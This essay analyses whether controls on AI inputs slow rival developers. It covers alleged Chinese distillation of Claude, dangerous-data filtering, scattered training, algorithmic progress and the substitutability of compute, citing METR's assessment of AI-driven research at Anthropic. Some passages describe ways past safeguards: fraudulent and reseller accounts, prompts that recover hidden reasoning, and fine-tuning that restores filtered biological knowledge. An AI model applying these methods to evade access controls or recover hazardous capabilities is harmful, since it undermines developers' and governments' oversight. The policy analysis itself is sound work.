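In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and DeepSeek for 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which partly recovers the reasoning that providers hide. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

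Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made over about six weeks in spring 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the total at about 45 million and stresses that these are Anthropic's own allegations. Earlier, when R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models.

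In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) added StepFun and Z.AI to the list and called distillation the core of all six companies' development strategy. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out almost seven months before GPT-5, so those outputs can only have gone into later versions. They also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3.

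Chinese officials told American officials in July that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation is legal, and American companies routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

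Anthropic responded by building systems to detect distillation, checking educational and start-up accounts more strictly, and sharing information with other developers. In July it expanded these efforts after reports that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, had reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. The September advisory also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

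Chinese researchers say this is now happening. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes an article in The Information in which they describe weaker answers for suspicious accounts and a statistical fingerprint in the text. An honest customer whose account looks suspicious may therefore get worse answers without knowing it.

A patient distiller would still be hard to catch. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so 4 billion tokens would be 160,000 to 400,000 exchanges. Anthropic found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Spread over 20,000 accounts, that would be 8 to 20 exchanges each. This would not produce a frontier model, but it could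 transfer a good deal of reasoning skill.

Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, or use an open-weight model as the teacher. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes the purchase of conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives an example of open-weight teaching: Thinking Machines, an American company, used synthetic data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. But if the developers of open models depend on American models as teachers, a successful crackdown would gradually make the open teachers worse too.

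### How much distillation narrows the gap

Nobody has directly measured how many months of progress Chinese developers gain from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. SCSP, which is also worried about distillation, concedes that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from China's own engineering.

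The timing does not fit Washington's view very well. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the alleged campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of that period came before them, although R1, which accounted for the last part of the fall, came after they began. By November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way, the lead had grown again to about 9 points.

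Epoch AI's essay comes closest to estimating how far distillation can make up for a gap in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for R1 itself, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 34%. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat similar open models after training on a sixth as much text. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

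Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year and better methods add at least another factor of three, so effective compute grows at least twelvefold a year. At twelvefold, a threefold saving in compute is worth roughly five months and a fivefold saving roughly eight. If methods improve faster, the saving is worth less time.

DeepSeek's own researchers reached a similar figure. According to Parekh's summary, they estimated in October 2026 that the American lead, then three to six months, could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. They know the subject well, but this was a guess made in an internal discussion, and the account passed through several people before it became public.

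The effect on particular models is harder to judge. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. That same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, but only if it loses its overseas computing power.

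On November 19, a new American rule began requiring licenses for data centers abroad that offer Chinese customers large amounts of advanced computing. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the rule and the distillation crackdown together could widen the gap through 2027. If the gap does widen, it will be very hard to tell which measure was responsible.

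Several writers expect the crackdown to matter less than that. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models are a good way to start training a model to reason but far from the main source of Chinese progress. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's final performance, requires the student model to learn from its own attempts, so the developer must pay for the compute to generate them. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new area, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

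A cutoff that delayed a rival by three to eight months would be useful for rival denial but would do little for threshold denial, because the rival would still reach any fixed level of capability within the year.

### Removing dangerous data before training

Developers can also withhold data from their own models. The best experiment on this is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested whether a model that never reads about dangerous biology can be made to learn it later. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. To filter the text, they used a quick first check to flag documents, then a slower classifier to examine only those.

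The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (about 225 million words) of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few dozen. This makes sense because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and a filtered model never learned it.

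The protection has limits. The filtered models could use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so someone with a search tool and the right documents could get around the filter. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering also works only if every publisher of a capable model does it, since an attacker can download an unfiltered one. It would do little against hacking, because that skill comes with general programming ability, which no developer will filter out.

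The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on sequences from viruses that infect people and recovered some of the missing ability. They could do so because the sequences are in public databases.

Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control access to the data itself, with tiers of restriction like laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest rules would cover a small part of it, such as measurements of which mutations help a dangerous virus spread or evade immunity. Unlike a gene sequence, such a measurement can take months of work in a high-security laboratory, so an attacker cannot easily produce a substitute.

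### Where data binds

The usual objection to treating data as a strategic control is that data spreads and people can make more of it. Interconnected describes the data industry as low-margin and easy to enter, so Chinese suppliers will meet Chinese demand. On this view, ending distillation would be a temporary setback that hurts independent start-ups more than large technology companies. This seems right for general models, since a large developer that loses one source of data has several others.

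Beijing may still think some data is worth guarding. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported in July that Beijing was considering controls on training data, model weights and chip designs. Its policy package for manufacturing, published in January, also encouraged distillation.

Data is more likely to be a chokepoint when a capability is narrow and depends on facts that nobody can work out or simulate. A small targeting model needs pictures of particular military equipment, and a model that predicts how a virus will behave needs experimental results. In both cases, a few organizations hold the data before publication and can withhold it with little effect on other users. Published data is as hard to recall as published model weights, so a government that wants to restrict hazardous biological results has to do so before they leave the laboratory.

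## The case that no single input binds for long

Weights, data and know-how spread when people publish them or change jobs. Chips do not spread that way, but developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer of them. Some analysts conclude that every control on a single input will eventually stop working, and that a government relying on one should plan for that.

Chatham House, the British policy institute, wrote in April 2026 that "any single point of control will be circumvented." One reason is smuggling, allegedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Another is that developers short of chips adapt, as DeepSeek did by managing its chips' memory more carefully and training on synthetic data. Chatham House also thinks the race depends increasingly on how quickly a society puts AI to use, and smaller models running on ordinary chips can do much of that work.

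It recommends three layers of control: thresholds on training compute, limits on who may query a finished model, with which queries and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers. Getting past all three would be much harder than getting past one.

How much harder layered controls make evasion depends on whether the same trick defeats more than one layer. Suppose each of several layers stops 80% of attempts. If they fail independently, fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, but if one trick beats them all, 20% do. Identity checks on cloud customers strengthen a chip embargo because renting chips abroad is an obvious way around it. But someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine avoids both query limits and identity checks. Chatham House adds that layered controls need cooperation from allies because separate national rules leave gaps between jurisdictions.

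The prediction that controls "will be circumvented" also gives no date. ASML's control of EUV machines has lasted for years, and nobody has shown that any have reached China. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' compute. The disagreement is mostly about how long a control lasts.

### How governments could lose the option of restraint

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to impose general restraint. They fall into four groups, and Barnett rates how hard each would be to reverse.

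| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including heavier use of inference | Training spread over many sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without people | | |
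| Politics | | Dependence on AI; a less orderly balance of power | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

Everything in the first column is knowledge or a file, and once a training method is widely known, nobody can make it secret again. Most of the reversible items are political decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, so a refusal today need not be permanent. These ratings are Barnett's judgments, though, and a possible political change could still take decades.

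The routes also reinforce one another. A few thousand untracked chips hardly matter while training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips, but they matter a great deal once it takes 1,000.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and therefore wants governments to act early. That argument justifies cheap precautions better than expensive ones. Most of the precautions Barnett proposes are fairly cheap, such as putting location tracking in new chips and steering small buyers towards renting chips in large data centers.

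### How fast the compute requirement falls

The argument rests mainly on algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that as the same model takes less compute to train, inspectors have to monitor more chips to catch it.

Barnett's range for how fast the compute requirement falls, 3 to 60 times a year, is wide partly because its two ends come from studies that measured different things. The 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models up to 2023 and only the main stage of training. The 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from later stages of training. Scher grouped the models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, found the least compute used to reach each score, and measured how fast that amount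 fell.

Scher calls this catch-up progress, and it is usually faster than progress at the frontier. A developer catching up knows the goal is reachable and can often train on a stronger model's outputs. Catch-up is the right thing to measure for controls, because the question is how soon somebody else can reproduce a capability.

The data are also thin. Scher's rates for individual benchmark scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of nearly 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how a single pair of models can distort such results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that difference would be a 240-million-fold improvement.

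A critic who commented on Scher's post objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models partly replace training compute with inference. The critic still expected the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models to fall about 13-fold in the following year. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI essay, personally guesses that the drop is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

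### Turning a shortage of compute into years

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, an actor with 1/G of the compute needed today reaches that capability after ln G / ln g years.

| Fall in the requirement per year | 10 times too little compute | 100 times too little | 1,000 times too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
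| 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The first column also shows how much delay a control adds if it cuts a target's compute tenfold, as an embargo might. The added delay is the same however far behind the target already was.

The table assumes that the target's compute stays constant and that new methods help it as much as they help everyone else. The second assumption is doubtful because some methods bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% of the compute in a small run and 75% in a large one. In experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design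 in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The study attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such scale-dependent innovations, although this estimate relies on extrapolating far beyond the experiments.

An actor with little compute may therefore improve more slowly than the headline rates imply. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of each year's public training recipe and dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a halving each year. At that rate, closing a 100-fold compute gap would take about seven years.

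But Patel and Han left out the later stages of training and distillation, which help latecomers a lot. A group working alone from published methods is probably near the slow end of the range, and one that can train on a leading model's answers is closer to the fast end.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next few years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict unseen text. Since early 2026, this error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Both more compute and better methods contribute to the decline, so its pace doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. Outsiders will benefit from whatever OpenAI has discovered only when they learn of it or rediscover it.

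### Old capabilities and new ones

Cheaper training helps the leaders too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time, so more actors can reach it. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model each year.

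Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with fixed budgets. As methods and chips improve, the large developer reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to something the other two cannot build.

Suppose that methods improve tenfold a year, everybody learns them at once, and the leader has 100 times as much compute as a follower. The follower can build today's best model two years from now. By then the leader's chips will also do 100 times as much, so the follower will still be two years behind. If the leader quadruples its compute each year and the follower adds none, the gap in compute grows to 1,600-fold in those two years. The follower would then need 3.2 years to match the leader's newest model.

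Compute can bind for rival denial and still fail for threshold denial, because a chip shortage keeps a competitor behind for as long as it lasts but only postpones the date on which the competitor acquires any one dangerous skill. Faster algorithmic progress brings that date forward and also shortens the competitor's delay. If algorithmic efficiency improves 60-fold a year, a 100-fold gap in compute delays a rival by only 1.1 years.

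Denying a rival an input can also fail if the capability has a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a better-funded laboratory gains almost nothing by improving on that. A lead matters most in direct contests, where a slightly better model beats a slightly worse one, and in open-ended work such as research. It may matter less for a small targeting model, which may only have to be good enough for its task.

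### Training on scattered machines

Compute controls also rely on large training runs happening in large buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways this could change. Big cloud companies could split a run among several of their own data centers, or many small owners could pool their machines over the internet.

Spreading a training run over several large sites is mainly a way to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that companies will build larger single sites first. Each of the dozen sites would still be a huge building with a known owner, so inspectors could find it.

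Pooling small machines is a more serious problem for inspectors. In ordinary training, chips exchange too much data at every step for internet connections to keep up. *Covenant-72B* (2026) had participants communicate infrequently and compress what they sent more than 146-fold. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links, while participants joined and left as they liked. The paper calls this the largest collaborative run of its kind. The model is about seven times the size of the 10-billion-parameter models that start-ups had previously trained this way.

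*Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run on less powerful hardware. The 330 participating machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of a data center with H100s. Each participant held only one section of the model, so nobody ever had all the weights.

These runs are still small. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and 1/200 of a 10<sup>26</sup> run. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match today's 10<sup>26</sup> runs in a little over two years. Scattered training is therefore most threatening when combined with better algorithms.

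Both projects let anyone join, so they provide little evidence about whether a group could do this secretly. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies, but expects that a competent adversary might evade the providers.

### What a year or two is worth

Defenders of temporary controls can accept nearly all of this argument, because a control that delays a dangerous capability by two years is still useful if somebody uses that time well. Pilz and colleagues argue that protection depends on the time between when a leading developer discovers a harmful capability and when malicious actors get it. During that time, developers would have to test their models thoroughly, tell the government what they find, and help build defenses.

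In cybersecurity, a leading developer could quickly use its model to find software flaws, and maintainers could fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Biology is less promising, because a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Vaccines and stockpiles also take longer to prepare than software updates. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict capabilities that favor the attacker this heavily before those capabilities spread.

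The time could also go into learning to supervise AI systems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes prediction error on unseen text as a shared measure of progress. He wants each developer to set limits based on this and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached a given milestone. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

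Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, mostly because of o3's reinforcement learning. A limit on one stage of training would give developers a reason to put more effort into the others.

A treaty between rivals would take longer to put in place than most of these delays would last. Ansari cites estimates that it would take roughly six to eight years to get tamper-proof meters into enough chips. A 100-fold shortage of compute lasts that long only if algorithms improve by less than about 2.2 times a year, which is near the bottom of the published range. Governments that started work on the meters only after a dangerous capability appeared would probably run out of time, unless they also slowed the research that reduces the compute needed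 for training.

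## How far one input can replace another

An actor short of chips can wait for better methods, but it can also try to make up for the shortage now with more researchers, better data or longer running times. How well that works depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Supporters of chip controls usually assume σ for compute is well below 1, while people who expect the controls to fail assume it is higher. Hardly anyone has measured it, and the main attempt produced two opposite results.

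### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can swap research compute for staff, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company should end up with four times as much research compute per employee if σ is 2, and the same amount if σ is 0. The companies' compute per employee grew very fast, and the paper's estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and staff strong substitutes.

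Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models, not just compute. When those models become 100 times larger, the same number of experiments takes 100 times as much compute. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that firms need the inputs in fixed proportions.

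The answers differ because the price of the input falls in one version and rises in the other. In both, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. One version uses the price of raw compute, which was falling, so the growing share means companies were using compute in place of other things. The other uses the cost of one frontier-scale experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. If companies spent a larger share on compute despite that rising cost, they probably couldn't replace it with other things.

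The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This gives every company the same number of frontier-scale experiments in every year, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. It also puts the training figures on both sides of the equation, so errors in those figures can look like complementarity. The one-third ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024, since Epoch AI estimated that most of the company's research and development compute went to research and experiments. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

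The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. With data from 2020 onwards only, σ drops to 1.49. With a different way of calculating compute prices, it drops to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements, though it is too close to 1 to be sure. The frontier-experiments estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in every variation, but all the variations use the same one-third assumption.

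The choice of σ matters a great deal to a government considering an embargo. The table below shows what happens to a developer that loses nine-tenths of its research compute, assuming the same output share of 0.4 as in the earlier calculations.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Research effort left | Staff needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 0.56 | About 2 times as many |
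| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, different compute prices | 0.37 | About 7 times as many |
| 0.61 | A common assumption in growth models | 0.26 | No number is enough |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | 0.10 | No number is enough |

A country with plenty of engineers could cope with the embargo in the first row, but in the last two rows it could not make up the loss even by hiring every researcher in the world. The table covers only research. Even in the first row, the embargo would also shrink the developer's training runs and the number of customers it could serve.

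The last row applies only if the developer keeps experimenting at the same scale. If it switched to models a tenth of the size, it could run as many experiments as before. So even a σ of zero would mainly help with rival denial, not threshold denial.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), written before *The Closing Window*, Barnett listed 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett then found the paper that introduced each method and added up the compute used in its experiments.

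Many of the 36 methods took very little computing to develop. Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a single machine with eight GPUs, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is 2.5 million times as large. Nine of the methods took almost no computing, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model, though some of the nine needed many chips at once for a short test.

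Barnett then asked which of these methods researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states because those states already have enough hardware.

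These figures could err in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often leave it to others to test whether a method works at a much larger scale, so developing the methods took more compute than the papers report. Barnett also had to leave out closed developers' unpublished methods and everything after the main training stage. But researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully, so some of the methods counted as blocked might have appeared anyway.

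Developing new methods is also getting more expensive. The compute used to develop one, leaving out methods that needed almost none, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown only 1.3-fold. If the trends continue, a typical discovery in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which is still a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A large company under an embargo can probably get 1,000 chips, but most universities can't.

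Barnett's count is easier to reconcile with a low σ than it first appears, because finding an idea may take little compute while proving that it works at frontier scale takes a lot. The leader has to run those tests, but a follower who reads the paper or hires somebody who saw the results gets a tested idea without running them. The same σ therefore needn't apply to both, and a shortage of compute for experiments may hurt a country at the frontier more than one that is copying it.

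### Other pairs of inputs

Some research assumes from the start that AI's inputs are complements. In *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025) apply Kremer's O-ring theory to six leading developers. They argue that compute, data, talent, capital and energy "cannot compensate for each other", since chips and power, for example, are useless without each other. They score how exposed the supply of each input is and combine the scores into an index of 0.82 out of 1. They rate energy as more exposed than compute, at 0.90 versus 0.85.

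Their formula does not match that description, though. It multiplies the five inputs together, each raised to an exponent, which is the Cobb-Douglas case with σ equal to 1. If each exponent were one fifth, halving one input would lower the product by 13%, and doubling another would fully make up for it. The product falls to zero only if one input is lost completely. Pirrone and colleagues accept some trade-offs, such as China's use of abundant electricity to run larger clusters of less efficient chips. Their index is a useful list of where supply could fail, but it isn't evidence about σ, because they chose the formula before looking at any data.

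Researchers have measured how far model size and training text can replace each other. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a scaling law in which a model's error is the sum of a constant, a term that shrinks as the model grows and a term that shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The exponents, about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for text, imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.75 to 0.78. Size and text are therefore complements, and a developer who runs out of text gains less and less from a bigger model.

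Better text, unlike more text, can replace compute. In Patel and Han's experiment, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 12. Their models used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations and the tests were fairly easy, so the figure may not hold for large models. Still, the result suggests that somebody with good data and few chips is better off than their chip count implies.

### Training compute and running time

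A developer can also replace some training compute with inference compute, which is used to run the model. A weaker model can reach a better answer by reasoning for longer, or by trying many times and keeping the best attempt. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the model answers straight away might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model uses more compute at inference. That smaller run falls below both the European threshold and the former American one. Ansari also found that the European, American and British rules put no duties on inference.

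The smaller model needs the extra running time for every answer. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations and the smaller model needs 1,000 times as many to match the larger one. The compute saved on training would then cover about 100 million answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could use that up in a day, so it would do better to train the larger model. A group that wants a few thousand good answers would use far less than it saved. With 100 H100s, at the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, it could produce about 2,500 a day.

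Extra attempts become a poorer substitute as a model's success rate falls. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries needs about 460 tries for a 99% chance of at least one success. One that succeeds once in 10,000 tries needs about 46,000, and extra tries don't help a model that never succeeds. Opus 4.6 wrote a working Firefox attack twice in several hundred attempts, which is a low rate but high enough for more tries to help.

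Epoch AI has some evidence that inference compute, the compute used to run a model, accounts for part of recent progress. It found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time that developers increased inference compute and used more reinforcement learning. But one of its four measures, which uses a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Perhaps models improve less when they cannot spend more compute on a problem. Epoch AI instead suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of test.

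Replacing training with inference weakens a threshold on training much more than it weakens a chip embargo, because the developer still needs chips. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or restricting inference, and commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running models on its own machines.

### When AI does the research

If AI systems can do researchers' work, labor is no longer scarce, and the effect on progress depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu analyze this for a company with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, AI researchers could improve their own methods faster and faster, provided new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute for experiments stops the acceleration unless each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this exception implausible because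 human researchers could then have set off the same acceleration by themselves.

Tadepalli made a newer calculation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), using an assumed σ with a baseline of 0.61. The baseline comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the whole economy, and economists generally base such values on how firms combine capital and labor. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration needs AI to take over more research tasks and also to do each task with less compute. If compute per task doesn't fall, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work as AI takes on more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability that the acceleration will happen.

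Tadepalli found that knowing σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing how fast AI gets cheaper to run would remove 45%. But the simulations only allowed values of σ between 0 and 0.83, which excludes the case in which the inputs are substitutes, so σ could matter more than this result implies. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges, and that is the input most likely to run short.

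The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the measured speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

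METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. So extra labor, most of it from AI, seems to have produced progress that the usual growth in compute would not have. This is evidence against a σ of exactly zero with compute as the scarce input, because in that case more labor would have added nothing.

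Anthropic's acceleration is consistent with compute and labor being substitutes, but also with their being fairly strong complements. If compute's output share is 0.4, unlimited labor could double research effort without any extra chips even at a σ of about 0.43. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3, which would require a σ of only 0.22.

Anthropic has replaced some human work with inference compute while its training compute kept growing. This did not replace chips with labor, because AI systems that do research run on chips. That makes a chip shortage more of an obstacle for a rival under an embargo.

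The acceleration might also have other causes. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic got the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning a year later, and AI assistants contributed little. METR also thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so it and nostalgebraist disagree mainly about 2026.

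Faster coding may not speed up research by as much either. One commenter discussing an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa considered researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If research required coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double their output.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence for a high σ, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't tell whether METR found that experiments need less compute than people feared, or only that Anthropic has enough chips for now.

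OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting unseen text, are even harder to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. The logarithm of the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. AI systems doing research may have contributed to the faster decline, but the figures do not separate their effect from that of larger training runs or human research.

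gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation that needs no AI researchers at all. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of chips within a few months. That would be typical of complements, since the chips and the ideas were worth little until the missing piece arrived. gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as established fact, but it fits the timing well.

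### What evidence would settle σ

The estimates first need better data. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute each company spent on research, which the companies know. Yearly figures for research compute, research staff and the number of experiments near frontier scale would replace the one-third assumption and make the second estimate much more reliable. Anthropic has already shown METR its training compute in each area of work. It regards such details as useful to competitors, but it might share them with researchers who publish only the estimate of σ.

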